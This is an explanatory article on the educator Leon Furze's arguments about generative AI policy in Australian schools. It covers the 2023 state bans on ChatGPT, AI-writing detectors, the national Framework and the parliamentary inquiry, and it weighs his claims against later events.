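# Leon Furze on generative AI policy in Australian schools

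## Who Leon Furze is and how Australia makes school AI policy

Leon Furze is an educator, researcher and consultant in Victoria, Australia, who writes about generative AI in education and advises schools on it. Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, audio or video using patterns learned from training data. Most schools first encountered it through ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI released in late 2022. During 2023, Furze argued against the state education departments that blocked ChatGPT on school networks, and he gave qualified support to the national framework that education ministers approved that October. Since then, much of his work has been helping individual schools write their own rules.

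### From head of English to consultant

Furze came to the subject through English teaching. He told Tales 4 Teaching, a Deakin University podcast, that he trained in the United Kingdom as a teacher of English, media and drama, moved to Australia in 2009 and taught in south-west Victoria until 2022. He became a head of English in 2016 or 2017. He was also Director of Learning and Teaching at Monivae College in regional Victoria, where the leadership team reworked the curriculum for Years 9 to 12, according to Teacher magazine. People in such posts have to turn policy into timetables and assessment tasks, and Furze draws on that experience. In *What Curriculum Leaders Need to Know About GenAI*, he wrote that policies that start from IT and business concerns "often don't align with classroom logic".

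He began a doctorate at Deakin on 15 November 2022, fifteen days before ChatGPT appeared. Furze writes in *Teachers and writers coming to terms with generative AI* that the project began as a study of digital writing and became a study of how generative AI affects the professional identity of people who teach writing. For nine months he worked with a group of teachers as a "community of practice", a group whose members learn by comparing and discussing their own work. He interpreted the results using theories of power and identity, drawing on Michel Foucault and the linguist James Paul Gee. In *PhD Retrospective Part 2*, from May 2026, he recalled that several participants disliked the technology as writers but still used it for CVs, job applications and mandatory lesson plans. Some felt guilty about using a tool their school had banned.

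Deakin certified the thesis complete that same month. The research gave Furze close knowledge of how a small number of teachers reacted in the first years of ChatGPT. He describes its contribution as an understanding of what the technology meant for teachers and writers just after ChatGPT's release. A study of this kind cannot show whether a ban or a policy changed what students learned. His other research is more practical, and the peer-reviewed papers he lists in *Publications* include several on the AI Assessment Scale, a framework he co-developed for deciding how much AI use an assessment task should allow.

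Furze also earns his living from the subject. He is Director of Furze Smith Consulting and offers schools consultation, professional learning, advisory work and online courses, according to *Contact*, a page on the site that carries his guidelines for a Victorian network of school staff. His commentary and business developed together, and he dates his change from would-be literacy consultant to full-time writer and consultant on AI to a blog post of January 2023. His newsletter has more than 9,000 subscribers. In the November 2026 issue, *Closing the AI Capability Gap in Education*, he told them that every education provider should make it a priority to close the gap between what AI is and what people think it is. In the accompanying blog post, *We Can't Understand What We Can't See*, Furze (2026) traced this gap to the distance between the most powerful models and the free or workplace versions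 that most people use. That distance is real and his diagnosis is reasonable, but a few lines after presenting the problem in the newsletter, he announced a 20-week course for people who lead AI in schools and other education organisations.

Furze is a consultant who trains staff to use and govern AI, so he stands to gain when schools allow it and must write their own rules. His opposition to bans and his advice on school-level governance both suit that financial interest. But he also defends the right of teachers to refuse AI entirely, and he has attacked Microsoft for offering teachers push-button lesson plans. He has written openly about the "two competing interests" of his academic self and his consultant self, and thinks the tension has done more good than harm. Readers can judge that for themselves, since most of what he has argued about school policy can be checked against public documents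 and later events.

### Who decides

No single authority makes AI policy for Australian schools. The states and territories run government schools, while Catholic and independent schools largely govern themselves. In its 2024 report on generative AI in education, a House of Representatives committee described these authorities as responsible for their own systems, and therefore for implementing any national guidance (Parliament of Australia, *Integration practices and policies*). The curriculum already works this way. The Australian Curriculum, Assessment and Reporting Authority, a national agency, sets what students should learn, each state or territory decides how to implement it, and teachers choose how to teach it.

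The federal education minister can commission an inquiry or provide funding, but does not control any schools. National guidance depends on federal, state and territory ministers agreeing on a text. The National AI in Schools Taskforce, a body of governments, school sectors and national agencies, wrote the text on generative AI for them. Ministers also gave $1 million to Education Services Australia, a company they jointly own, to set out what schools should expect of AI products, including protection for student data. The House committee later often had to phrase its recommendations to the federal government as things to "encourage" or to do "in conjunction with the States and Territories".

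A state education department can therefore block ChatGPT only on the networks and devices it manages, not in independent schools or on students' phones and home connections. The committee found that some government schools and some independent schools banned generative AI at first, while others embraced it. South Australia's education department began work in 2023 on its own filtered chatbot, built with Microsoft. Pymble Ladies' College, an independent school in Sydney, planned to appoint sixty "AI champions" during 2024 to promote the technology among colleagues.

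Companies also set rules. OpenAI's terms, as the committee reported them in 2024, barred children under 13 from using ChatGPT and required parental consent for users aged 13 to 18. The ministers' framework set no minimum age, so on paper the supplier decided whether a ten-year-old could use the product.

Ministers published the Australian Framework for Generative AI in Schools (the Framework) a year and a day after ChatGPT's release, which was quick by the standards of education policy. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, according to Parliament of Australia's *Introduction* to the committee's report, and several state departments blocked it early in 2023. The committee opened its inquiry on 24 May, after a referral from the federal education minister, Jason Clare, and asked for submissions by 14 July, according to Parliament of Australia's *Inquiry into the use of generative artificial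 intelligence* (2023). The Taskforce's draft framework went out for public consultation in July, and the committee held its first hearing on 6 September. Ministers approved the Framework on 5 October and published it on 1 December.

### What Furze told the inquiry

Furze appeared before the committee in late 2023 for the Victorian Association for the Teaching of English (VATE). He sat on its governing council and appeared with its president, Jo O'Mara, and its education officer, Emma Jenkins. VATE (2024) reported that it was the only professional teaching association the committee invited to speak. It had surveyed its members beforehand, and Furze had co-written a separate submission for the national English teachers' association, so he was speaking partly for colleagues and partly for himself. The fullest statement of his side is his January 2024 post, *Comments at the Parliamentary Inquiry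 for Generative AI in Schools*, which contains his remarks from the official transcript, edited for clarity. The post omits the committee's questions and his colleagues' answers, and quotations here use his edited wording.

He was hopeful about creative software such as Adobe Premiere Pro and Photoshop, professional video and image editing programs that English, media and art classes might use. He argued that generative features make such programs easier to learn and teach. Using these features is very different from asking a chatbot for a finished essay, because the student is already making something and the AI removes a technical obstacle.

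Furze wanted less talk of cheating. He told the committee that a fixation on it would leave teachers policing fairly minor misbehaviour and wasting time on detection software, "which doesn't work". Other evidence to the inquiry also cast doubt on detectors. Parliament of Australia's *Impacts on teachers and education system* records a warning from the University of Melbourne, which had helped to test a Turnitin detector, that such tools may be more likely to flag human writing as machine-made when the author uses simple or predictable words. This is a problem for schools because many honest students write that way.

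He was doubtful about chatbot tutors such as Khanmigo, made by the American non-profit Khan Academy. He objected that they draw on a large but fairly uniform body of data and so carry a limited view of the world. He acknowledged the appeal of giving every child a personal tutor, particularly when schools cannot find enough teachers. Speaking as a parent and a board member of the charity Reframing Autism, he said it "might work for 80 percent of the population", but that children at either end of the curve might be worse served.

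The figure is illustrative. Furze cited no trial or survey for it, and his argument would be much the same at 70 or 90 percent. He reasons that a system trained mostly on typical material will suit typical learners, and that a child who thinks or communicates differently will get answers made for somebody else. A serious counterargument is that children far from the middle often get the least time from a single teacher with a full class, so a patient tool that adapts to them could help them most. The committee leaned towards this view and favoured AI "study buddies", to be trained on more local and inclusive data. Better data would meet part of Furze's objection, but not his concern that a child could come to rely on a narrow kind of interaction. He conceded that a chatbot probably has far more information about Marxism than he does, but he values the quality of the exchange as well as the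 quantity of content.

The Parliament of Australia reported that there was as yet no compelling evidence that generative AI tools benefited learning. This made Furze's caution about tutors easier to defend than the committee's enthusiasm, though the lack of evidence in 2024 does not count against later tutors.

Deskilling was the worry most closely related to his doctorate. Teachers who hand over lesson planning and resource making may lose the ability to do either well, and VATE's members were uneasy about AI being used to "run off" such material. Yet Furze's own book, *Practical AI Strategies*, includes ways of using generative AI to help with lesson planning, and Teacher magazine published an extract on the subject. The two positions can be reconciled if the teacher does the thinking and uses the software only for some of the typing. It is hard to say in general how to separate the two,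 and he did not do so for the committee.

He also objected that technology companies and the people deploying their products were shaping much of the discussion about AI in schools. He wanted teacher associations in all subjects to have more influence over how the tools support teachers. His objection raises a fair point about interests, which applies to consultants as well as software firms. Associations have interests too, but their members have to deal with the results in class. English teachers also complained that they would be left to teach AI ethics.

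As a consultant, Furze goes through a teacher's working day with school staff and looks for jobs that AI could take over or reduce. When they find one that AI can do very easily, he asks whether anyone needs to do it at all. This question may be the most useful part of his evidence. His example was end-of-term reports. Teachers at some schools spend many hours on them, and AI could write them faster, but other schools have dropped them and collect the comments that teachers have already made on assessment tasks. Automating the reports would save time but leave parents with documents that nobody had really written. The participants in his doctoral study fit this pattern, since the documents they were content to give to AI included lesson plans that they had to produce whether or not they saw the point. A classroom teacher usually cannot abolish a report that the school requires, so the question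 has to go to principals, and sometimes above them.

Furze twice called himself optimistic at the hearing, but within weeks he sounded warier. Writing in The Conversation in December 2023, just after the Framework came out, he and Lucinda McKnight, a Deakin researcher who had also given evidence to the inquiry, said that over the previous twelve months they had "moved from optimism to a much more cautious stance". The two statements conflict less than they seem to, because his optimism at the hearing was about the technology's power and creative uses, while the article dealt with routine use across a whole school system, where he and McKnight saw little research showing a benefit and a great deal of new work for teachers. By early 2024, by his own later account, his writing had become angrier and he was more willing to name companies. He kept using the tools himself, and by mid-2024 he was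 building apps with Claude, the AI model made by the American company Anthropic.

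## The 2023 bans on ChatGPT and Furze's case against them

Five of Australia's six states blocked ChatGPT in their government schools in January and February 2023. New South Wales was the first, before students returned from the summer holidays. Its filter covered student devices as well as personal devices on the school network, according to SBS's *Cheating with ChatGPT?*. Queensland and Tasmania followed in late January (Pearlman, 2023, *Australian states block ChatGPT in schools*, The Straits Times). Western Australia blocked ChatGPT at the start of the school year. Victoria blocked it in February for both staff and students, according to 3AW's *Victorian state schools ban ChatGPT AI tool*.

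The departments gave several reasons for the bans, though most of the headlines were about cheating. New South Wales wanted time to review how schools could use the technology safely. Western Australia wanted to stop students handing in machine-written work, according to *WA schools and the use of AI*, an article in the state school teachers' union magazine, Western Teacher. Tasmania cited OpenAI's terms of service, which then required users to be at least 18. The Canberra Times reported that Victoria's department also cited the age limit.

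South Australia allowed ChatGPT in schools, except for exams and graded work. Its education minister, Blair Boyer, wanted schools to teach students "the upsides, the pitfalls" and how to work with it.

### The departments' case

The departments knew that their filters did not work outside school. Lisa Rodgers, the head of Western Australia's department, told The West Australian, "We can't stop what people are doing outside of school." She was happy for teachers to use ChatGPT at home to prepare resources. Victoria's department called its block an interim measure while it prepared advice for schools.

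ChatGPT was about two months old, and nobody had worked out what it did with what children typed into it. Under the 18-plus rule, a teacher who opened it with a Year 9 class would have been asking the class to break the supplier's terms. The departments wanted to avoid endorsing a product before they had checked it. A filter achieves that even if students can still use ChatGPT at home, so home use is not a strong objection. This is a good argument for a block of a few months, but it gets weaker the longer the block lasts.

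### "Beyond Cheating"

In *Beyond Cheating*, a January 2023 blog post, Furze called banning and blocking ChatGPT "not just impractical" but irresponsible, though he accepted that some students would use it to cheat. Many others also opposed the bans. Pearlman found that education experts largely wanted schools to allow the chatbot, and Vitomir Kovanovic of the University of South Australia called the bans "symbolic". Furze went further because he thought the bans would do harm, and would harm some people more than others.

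Furze started with the gap between school sectors. System-wide technology bans in Australia tend to come from state departments, as they did with mobile phones and with YouTube in 2007, so they bind only government schools. He was soon proved right when Western Australia's Catholic system declined to follow the public schools and left the decision to principals, as the Busselton-Dunsborough Times reported. In March, CathNews (2023) reported that Melbourne's Catholic schools were being urged to use ChatGPT for teaching and assessment. By October, the federal education minister, Jason Clare, had made much the same complaint as Furze. "Private schools are using it now," he said in The Guardian's *Artificial intelligence such as ChatGPT to be allowed in Australian schools*, adding that it was "not fair" if some students had it and others did not.

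Furze also wrote that the bans put state school students at an "immediate disadvantage". This is harder to establish because it depends on whether using ChatGPT in class helped the other students, and the House committee had no compelling evidence that it did. State school students missed some practice with a tool they were likely to encounter at work, but nobody has shown that they learned less.

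His next point is the best in the post. Within state schools, he argued, a ban would really affect only students without a phone or a laptop at home, because the others would carry on using ChatGPT. This slightly overstates the case, since the filter also applied to well-equipped students during lessons, and in Victoria it stopped teachers demonstrating the tool. Furze also gave no figure for how many students lacked a device. But a block does hurt students whose only connection is the school's most. A school filter also cannot take away an advantage that students have at home, even if, as supporters of the bans argued, ChatGPT itself would widen the gap by favouring students with ready access to it.

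New South Wales later accepted much of this reasoning but chose a different remedy, its own chatbot, NSWEduChat. In 2025 the acting education minister, Courtney Houssos, said that giving it free to every student "[levels] the playing field", according to InnovationAus' *NSW rolls out EduChat AI tool to all public school students*. Students can log in from home, but they still need a device. A department can therefore agree with Furze about the digital divide and keep ChatGPT blocked if it offers a decent substitute, which no department had in January 2023.

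Furze's claim that censorship advertises the thing censored rests on thin evidence. He had talked to a few former students who were about to start tertiary study, and almost everything they had heard about ChatGPT concerned cheating. But they were no longer subject to school filters, and they had picked this up from general media noise. Announcements of bans probably added to that noise. Furze does not compare schools that blocked ChatGPT with schools that did not, so his post does not establish whether the bans led more students to cheat.

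Furze also worried that the focus on cheating obscured other problems. Language models reproduce the sexism and racism in their training data. ChatGPT's data then ended in 2021, and Furze compared using it to talking to someone whose knowledge stopped in 1955. Time magazine had reported on the low-paid Kenyan workers who filtered violent and sexual material for OpenAI. He thought schools had an obligation to discuss all this openly with students who were going to use the tool anyway. Schools did have that obligation, but they could still teach a lesson on Kenyan labour conditions with ChatGPT blocked on their networks. The block did prevent a live demonstration of bias, which was a real loss but a smaller one than Furze implied.

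Furze's last argument was about workload. He wrote that departments announce bans, and teachers then have to challenge students, ring parents, confiscate devices and pore over assignments. This conflates blocking the website with checking homework for machine writing. The filter works without teachers, but they have to check homework whether or not the school blocks the website, and South Australian teachers also had to keep AI out of graded work. Still, Rodgers supported his point when she defended Western Australia's ban by saying that teachers know their students and would recognise work that was not their own, since this left detection to teachers.

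The comparison with phone bans adds little to Furze's argument. He noted that students had flouted those bans, but in a caption to the same post he wrote that it was not yet clear whether they worked. The two cases also differ, because a teacher can see a phone and a phone ban can succeed just by making the school day calmer, whereas much of the fear about ChatGPT concerned work done at home. Even a very successful phone ban would therefore be little evidence for or against blocking a chatbot.

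Furze's post does not mention the age limit, which is a large gap. Tasmania gave the limit as its reason in January, and Victoria did the same in February. "They will use it anyway" is a poor answer to it, because a department that expects teenagers to ignore a supplier's terms does not have to organise a lesson in which they do so.

### How far the bans were lifted

By late March 2023, OpenAI had lowered ChatGPT's minimum age to 13. Victoria's education department then lifted its block for secondary students aged 13 and over but kept it for primary schools. Princes Hill Secondary College told parents of the change in *Department advice re ChatGPT and Artificial Intelligence*. The department had called the block interim and given the terms of service as its reason, and its decision to change the rule after the terms changed suggests that this reason was genuine.

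The other states moved more slowly. In July 2023 InnovationAus described ChatGPT as still "largely banned" in public schools, and reported that Western Australia had lifted its ban in May. Western Australia had lifted it only for teachers, and students were still banned from the site in late 2024, according to The West Australian's *Is Your Child's Teacher Using AI to Write Their School Report?* (2024). In the Australian Capital Territory, the Education Directorate's *Position statement on the use of AI in ACT public schools* (2025) confirmed in February 2025 that student Chromebooks still restricted AI applications. It is unclear when Queensland stopped blocking ChatGPT. By October 2023 it was trying out a different product, an adaptive quiz platform called Cerego, with 500 students in ten state schools, according to the Queensland Government's *Artificial Intelligence trial in Queensland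 state schools* (2023).

New South Wales never fully lifted its restrictions on students' use of generative AI. The NSW Department of Education's page on its own chatbot, *NSWEduChat*, last modified in June 2026, states that student use of generative AI on department networks "remains restricted" except for tools the department has assessed. In 2023 the department cited assessment rules and the need for time to conduct a review, but it now cites privacy, student safety and harmful content. The restriction has lasted more than three years, so it is hard to call it interim, though the department did use the time to build an alternative.

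Furze was too optimistic when he wrote in *Generative AI, plagiarism, and “cheating”* in September 2023 that the bans had "now been lifted in most jurisdictions". That may have been closer to the truth for teachers, but for students in government schools, Victoria is the only one of the five states where a clear reversal by that date is on record. Ministers approved the national Framework a few weeks later, and The Guardian reported that it would allow ChatGPT in all Australian schools from 2024, but several departments kept their filters on.

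What a government school student may use in 2026 depends heavily on the state:

- In South Australia, every public secondary student can use EdChat, the department's own chatbot. The South Australian Department for Education's *AI tool to roll out to all public high schools* (2025) announced the full rollout in September 2025.
- In New South Wales, students in Years 5 to 12 have NSWEduChat, which is designed to answer them with guidance and questions instead of finished work.
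- In Queensland, students in Years 7 to 10 can use Corella, the state's own tool, if the principal agrees and a parent consents, according to the Queensland Department of Education's *Generative AI*.
- In Victoria, schools choose their own tools. The Victorian Department of Education requires them to follow the supplier's age limit and to get parents' consent for any tool that needs more personal information than a school email address.
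- In Tasmania, the department told the ABC that it blocks AI apps and websites for all students on its devices and networks. AACRAO, an American association of college registrars, republished that report.

Western Australia has adopted the Framework, but its department's statement for the same ABC report did not mention whether students could now open ChatGPT.

Furze wanted schools to allow ChatGPT openly so that teachers and students could debate it together. Three of the states have instead given students a filtered chatbot that their education departments control. This answers his objection about unequal access reasonably well and gives the departments most of the control they wanted.

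Bans also continue outside Australia. New York City and Los Angeles, the two largest school districts in the United States, blocked ChatGPT within weeks of its release and softened their positions during 2023. Both restricted student AI again in September 2026, Mills Rodrigo (2026) reported in *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*. They have returned to an approach that Furze had described as a battle schools would probably lose.

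### Catching students with software

By September 2023 Furze had moved from criticising blocking to criticising detection, and he tried to persuade teachers that trying to catch AI use was futile. To demonstrate this, he put three paragraphs through GPTZero, a program that estimates how likely it is that a machine wrote a text. It gave a paragraph from his own blog a 48 percent chance of being AI-written and a paragraph by ChatGPT 53 percent. He then had ChatGPT reword its paragraph following some basic instructions, and the score fell to 36 percent, lower than the score for his own writing.

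Furze's three samples prove very little. He chose the texts himself, used one detector and ran it on one human author. One human paragraph is not enough to tell whether a detector wrongly flags one honest student in a hundred or one in five. The first two scores are not clearly wrong, since a school that flagged everything above 50 percent would have cleared Furze and caught ChatGPT, though by a margin far too small to justify accusing anyone. The rewording is more telling, because it took almost no effort and would have got ChatGPT's text past that same threshold.

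Furze connected this to his earlier argument about the digital divide. A fluent student can write better prompts or mix in some of their own prose, and one who pays for a stronger model can get text that a detector trained on older models will miss. Detectors are therefore most likely to catch the students with the fewest advantages. He also objected to putting students' work, which may be their intellectual property, into an outside company's software.

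Later reporting supports his worry about false accusations. In *Over a dozen unis are using AI to catch AI*, Bergin (2025) reported for the ABC that at least a dozen Australian universities were using AI to detect cheating and getting it wrong. Students lost time and money and suffered stress as a result. Stephanie Smail, also of the ABC, reported that detection tools had made mistakes at high schools, where some students got automatic zeros and others had to prove that they had not cheated. These cases show schools treating a score as proof, as Furze had warned against, but they don't show how often detectors fail or how many real cheats they catch.

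Teachers who give up on detectors still have to deal with AI cheating. Information Age reported on a 2025 survey of almost 3,400 New South Wales teachers from government, Catholic and independent schools, in which about half of the secondary teachers said they did not know how to prevent it. Furze's answer was to assume that students might use AI in any unsupervised task. He wrote that if a teacher needs to see what a student can do without AI, the work has to happen in person. For longer pieces, he suggested doing some of the drafting in class, keeping the drafts and talking to students about what they had written. Julie McGonigle, the head of St Andrew's Cathedral School in Sydney, had described a similar routine in January 2023, when she explained why her school did not need a ban.

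New South Wales has now gone a long way in this direction. In September 2026 it limited schools to one take-home task in the Higher School Certificate, the state's final school qualification, according to Cyber Daily's *NSW introduces new HSC rules* (2026). That task can be worth at most 15 percent of the school-based mark, which makes up half of the certificate, so take-home work can count for no more than 7.5 percent of the total. Furze might think that goes too far, since he had said he did not want all assessment supervised, and certainly not under exam conditions.

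## The national Framework and what Furze found wanting

Education ministers began work on national guidance in February 2023, the month Victoria blocked ChatGPT. They made generative AI a national education priority and promised schools an "evidence-informed, best practice framework". In March they agreed to set up the Taskforce to write it, according to Inside Government's *Australia opens draft schools AI framework for consultation*.

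The NSW Department of Education, the first department to block ChatGPT, ran the secretariat of the Education Ministers AI in Schools Taskforce. In July the Taskforce released a consultation paper, the *Australian Framework for Generative Artificial Intelligence in Schools*, with 22 draft principles and a short explanation of each. Comments closed on 16 August, and ministers approved the final text seven weeks later.

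### From draft to final text

The National AI in Schools Taskforce's *Australian Framework for Generative Artificial Intelligence in Schools* (2023) is seven pages long, but its principles and guiding statements take up only two. The six principles cover the use of AI in teaching, the wellbeing of everyone in the school community, openness about how the tools work, fair access, human accountability for decisions, and the protection of users and their data. Each principle has guiding statements under it, 25 in all, and each statement is one sentence long. The statements cover only generative AI, not other software such as programs that predict which students might drop out.

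The Taskforce called the Framework "aspirational in nature". It describes what safe and ethical use should look like but has no penalties or deadlines for schools. State departments and school sectors were supposed to align their own policies with it from the start of the 2024 school year.

The wording changed in several places between July and December:

| Guiding statement | Draft, July 2023 | Final text, December 2023 |
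|---|---|---|
| 1.3 Teacher expertise | No such statement | Tools support teachers' expertise, with teachers respected as "the subject matter experts within the classroom" |
| 3.3 Explainability | People can understand "the reasoning behind the AI model's outputs" | "vendors ensure that end users broadly understand the methods" and possible biases |
| 5.2 Reliability | Tools are "well understood before they are used" | Tools "are tested before they are used" |
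| 5.3 Monitoring | "schools regularly monitor" the tools and their effects | The impact of tools "is actively and regularly monitored" |
| 6.1 Student data | Tools respect privacy rights and comply with Australian law | Also limits the collection and retention of student data and bans its sale |

In his December 2023 post *Australian Framework for Generative AI in Schools*, Furze said the final text "hasn't changed a great deal", which understates the changes. The Taskforce replaced the draft's standard in 3.3, which no developer could meet, with one that a vendor could. It also stopped naming schools as the monitors in 5.3, though it did not name anyone else.

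Furze was "particularly pleased" with the new statement on teacher expertise. He thought using AI to produce stock lesson plans in bulk, even to save teachers time, would go against it. He wanted teachers to learn to use the technology to support what they already knew.

The Taskforce also cut the draft's explanations of each principle, which Furze did not mention. Some of them set out what developers should do, such as building their datasets ethically and supplying evidence that their products were fit for purpose. Furze later called the final text "a little bit thin on the ground" compared with international work, and part of what he found lacking had been in the draft.

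### Who is supposed to do the work

Furze called the Framework a step in the right direction, but his main criticism was that it left schools with problems only governments and developers could solve. A school cannot remove bias from a model it did not build, or control lawsuits over training data. The Framework calls for testing, monitoring and risk management, and Furze asked, "by whom?" In The Conversation, he and McKnight wrote that the Framework put "an extraordinary onus on schools and teachers", who might lack the qualifications, time and money for the work.

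Only five of the 25 guiding statements specify who has to act. Schools must teach students about generative AI tools (1.2) and comply with copyright law (6.5). Teachers and school leaders must keep control of decisions (5.1), students and staff must take care with what they type into the tools (6.3), and vendors must explain their products (3.3). None of the 25 assigns a task to a government or an education department.

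Furze's question is therefore stronger than his criticism, because the Taskforce mostly left open who should do the work, rather than giving schools work they could not do. The work probably falls to whoever chooses the tool. In New South Wales and South Australia, the education department chooses, and it has the resources to test a chatbot properly. An independent school, or a Victorian government school that picks its own tools, may have to rely on one IT manager and the supplier's assurances.

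Furze's best example is Statement 5.2, which requires testing without specifying who must do it. His weakest is explainability. He quoted Statement 3.3 without its opening words, which make vendors responsible, and objected that even developers do not always know how their models work. This is a good objection to the draft but a much weaker one to the final text, because a vendor can explain in broad terms how a language model produces text without being able to trace how it produced a particular answer.

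Furze soon read the statement differently. In his March 2024 video *Understanding the Australian Framework for GenAI in Schools*, he quoted 3.3 in full and said that it "pushes some of the responsibility back on to the vendors". He wanted vendors to be given more responsibility, and he had reason to, since they are under no obligation to follow an aspirational document. He also said that testing under 5.2 was partly beyond schools' control, since departments and companies would be pushing chatbots into classrooms.

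Furze set a stricter privacy standard than the Taskforce. The Framework calls only for staff and students to take "appropriate care" with what they enter, whereas Furze's rule in the video was never to put identifiable information into a generative AI tool. He wrote that schools could not "guarantee safety and privacy", days after researchers at Google DeepMind had extracted personal information from ChatGPT's training data. Any school can adopt his rule, though it still has to trust the supplier with everything else.

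He made a similar leap on bias when he said it was "arguably impossible" to use these models without reinforcing the biases in their training data, which would make statement 2.2, on diverse perspectives, unachievable. But a teacher can use a biased model without reinforcing its bias, for example by showing a class a stereotyped image and asking where the stereotype came from. By March 2024 Furze was recommending much the same approach.

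### Five additions

In The Conversation, Furze and McKnight asked for five additions to any later version. The first was a more honest stance on bias. The Taskforce had written of the "potential" for algorithmic bias, and they wanted it to state flatly that generative AI is biased. The explanations in the July draft had come closer to this. They included a sentence about language models learning from material with "embedded biases", and the Taskforce could easily have restored it.

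They also asked for evidence. Furze pointed out that ministers called the Framework "evidence-informed" although it cited no research, and that nobody had shown generative AI would improve education. Both points were true in 2023, and the House committee still had no compelling evidence of a benefit in August 2024.

The newest large set of results comes from the 2025 round of PISA, the OECD's international tests of 15-year-olds, in which half of Australian students reported using AI to help them learn at least once a week. Andreas Schleicher, the OECD's education director, said that students who used chatbots for particular tasks, such as summarising texts, scored lower in science on average than those who did not. Information Age's *Govt blames technology as student scores hit record low* (2026) described this use as contributing to the lower scores, a stronger claim than Schleicher's. Students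 who find reading hard may be the most likely to ask for a summary, and comparing averages cannot separate that from harm done by the chatbot. Furze's complaint about missing evidence therefore still stands, but the PISA results do not prove that AI damages learning.

Furze's evidence on transparency has dated more. In December 2023 he cited a Stanford University index on which the most open major model, Meta's Llama 2, scored 54 out of 100. That was a fair reason to doubt then that schools could find a transparent product, but a 2023 model's score cannot be used to judge the products schools are choosing between in 2026.

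The third addition concerned chatbots. Furze and McKnight argued that people tend to trust chatbots automatically, which can harm creativity and critical thinking. They wanted the Framework to specify which low-stakes tasks suit AI and to leave high-stakes marking to humans. Statement 5.1 keeps teachers accountable for decisions, but a teacher could satisfy it by approving marks that a machine had awarded. The addition would have ruled this out for high-stakes marking.

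They also wanted teachers to disclose their use of AI, including in lesson planning. Statement 3.2 says school communities should be "appropriately informed" when AI affects them, and a parent and a teacher could easily disagree about whether that covers a worksheet made with AI. The article called for disclosure of "all use", but three months later Furze said in the video that not every use needed it. He compared blanket disclosure to the tagline that iPhones add to emails, and thought a general note in the school's policies or user agreements would be enough. His later position is more workable, because parents would soon learn nothing from a label that appeared on everything.

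Their last request was for fuller recognition of teachers' expertise. Statement 1.3 covers subject knowledge, but teachers also know their students and how to teach their subject. The omission matters because subject knowledge is the part of a teacher's expertise that a chatbot can most easily imitate, so a company selling automated teaching could accept 1.3 as written.

### The case for broad principles

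The Taskforce had reasons for keeping the Framework general. In the consultation paper, it described the principles as a foundation for others' practical guidance, and it planned yearly reviews because the technology was changing quickly. A detailed guide to the chatbots of December 2023 would soon have been out of date.

The Framework's breadth also made agreement possible. When ministers released the text, South Australia's Blair Boyer said that failing to teach young people about AI would do them "an incredible disservice", and he promoted his department's own chatbot. Tasmania's Roger Jaensch talked about "minimising associated risks". The Australian Department of Education's *AI framework for schools released* quotes both. Both governments could sign the Framework because it left them free to carry on as before. The federal minister, Jason Clare, stressed its firmest line, that schools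 should not use products that sell student data.

This is a good defence of general wording about classroom practice, but it does not explain why the Taskforce left out who should do the testing, since naming a responsible body would not have tied the Framework to any product. In practice, the ministers responded with their $1 million for product expectations. The Australian Department of Education's *The Australian Framework for Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Schools* (2023) presents the money mainly as a way to update existing privacy and security rules.

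The Independent Education Union (IEU) represents 75,000 staff in non-government schools, preschools and colleges. In *Gaps remain in the AI framework for schools* (2024), published the week the Framework took effect, the union welcomed the recognition of teacher expertise but criticised the Framework for neglecting consultation, workload and the commercial influence of AI companies. Furze and McKnight had also raised workload and commercial influence, but the union's demands were more specific. It wanted a workload assessment before any decision to use AI in schools, paid time for training during working hours and a union seat on the Taskforce. It also wanted to require companies to consult classroom teachers and show that their products did not undermine academic integrity.

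### The inquiry, the review and the government's reply

The House committee's report of August 2024 gave considerable support to Furze's main criticism. The Australian Parliament's *List of recommendations* proposes that guiding statements that "general educators are not qualified to implement" should apply to technical staff instead. The committee also asked for a faster implementation plan, AI training, and hubs where institutions could get expert advice. It wanted the federal government to regulate education technology companies by law and make them disclose what data had trained their systems. These measures would have gone considerably further than the government pressure on developers that Furze had asked for. He was one of many witnesses, so the recommendations cannot be credited to him.

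The committee did not always agree with Furze. It wanted schools to use AI for lesson planning and reporting, but Furze feared that teachers would lose skills or automate documents nobody needed. It also proposed compulsory bias audits by the institutions that deploy AI. If that meant individual schools, they would have had to do the sort of work he thought they could not do.

Meanwhile the Taskforce was reviewing its own Framework. Ministers had promised a review within twelve months of the Framework's publication, and they endorsed it in June 2025, eighteen months after publication. The Australian Department of Education's *2024 Review of the Australian Framework for Generative Artificial Intelligence in Schools* is short and favourable. The Taskforce was "satisfied" that the Framework was evidence-informed best practice, though one of the projects it listed was still identifying possible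 research on AI and learning. It had consulted governments, school sectors and national agencies, which were also the groups its members came from.

The Taskforce also found that the Framework had "effectively predicted" emerging risks such as the growing use of deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video of real people. The word "deepfake" does not appear in the Framework. Furze had complained about this in December 2023, when he asked for specific advice on deepfakes and non-consensual explicit images made with AI. Statement 2.1, on protecting everyone's wellbeing and safety, is broad enough to cover deepfakes, but too broad to count as a prediction or to help a principal when a fake nude image of a student starts circulating.

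The federal government answered the committee in April 2026, after twenty months. The Australian Government (2026) supported one recommendation, full funding for public schools, which it had already agreed on with every state and territory. It noted all the others, neither accepting nor rejecting the proposals to regulate developers and move work to technical staff. Its stated reason was that decisions on specific programs and technologies in schools belong to the states, territories and non-government authorities. Those authorities do run the schools, but that is a poor reason for leaving the regulation of technology companies unanswered, since a federal law could apply to those companies in every state.

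The response partly answers the question "by whom?" By then, ministers had given Education Services Australia $1.8 million for product expectations. In 2024 the company added an AI module to the national scheme that assesses the security and privacy of school software. Vendors can check their own products against the module before submitting them for evaluation. A second standard, on ethics and human rights, was being piloted with a few vendors. The company was also working with the Australian Education Research Organisation on how to measure whether AI products help students learn. A school choosing a tool in 2026 can therefore get outside help with privacy and security, but the work on ethics and learning was unfinished more than two years after the Framework took effect.

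In November 2025 the eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, announced that a provider had withdrawn three widely used "nudify" deepfake services from Australia. The commissioner had formally warned the provider after people used the services to make sexual abuse material of Australian schoolchildren. Furze had called for this kind of action, which has to come from above school level.

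Ministers have not revised the Framework, so it includes none of the five additions. The Taskforce had promised another review for 2025, but in August 2026 the Australian Department of Education's *Australian Framework for Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Schools* page still had only the 2023 text, its poster and the 2024 Review. The union also did not get the Taskforce seat it requested. The government's April list of members includes the eSafety Commissioner, who was not on the 2023 list, but no union.

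Furze's view had changed little by December 2025, six months after ministers endorsed the review. In *What the National AI Plan Means for Schools*, Furze (2025) listed the Framework among policies that "haven't really been fleshed out" and mentioned criticism that it was under-resourced. He still called it the key document for AI in schools and urged leaders who had not read it to do so. He credited governments with committing early to letting schools explore AI safely.

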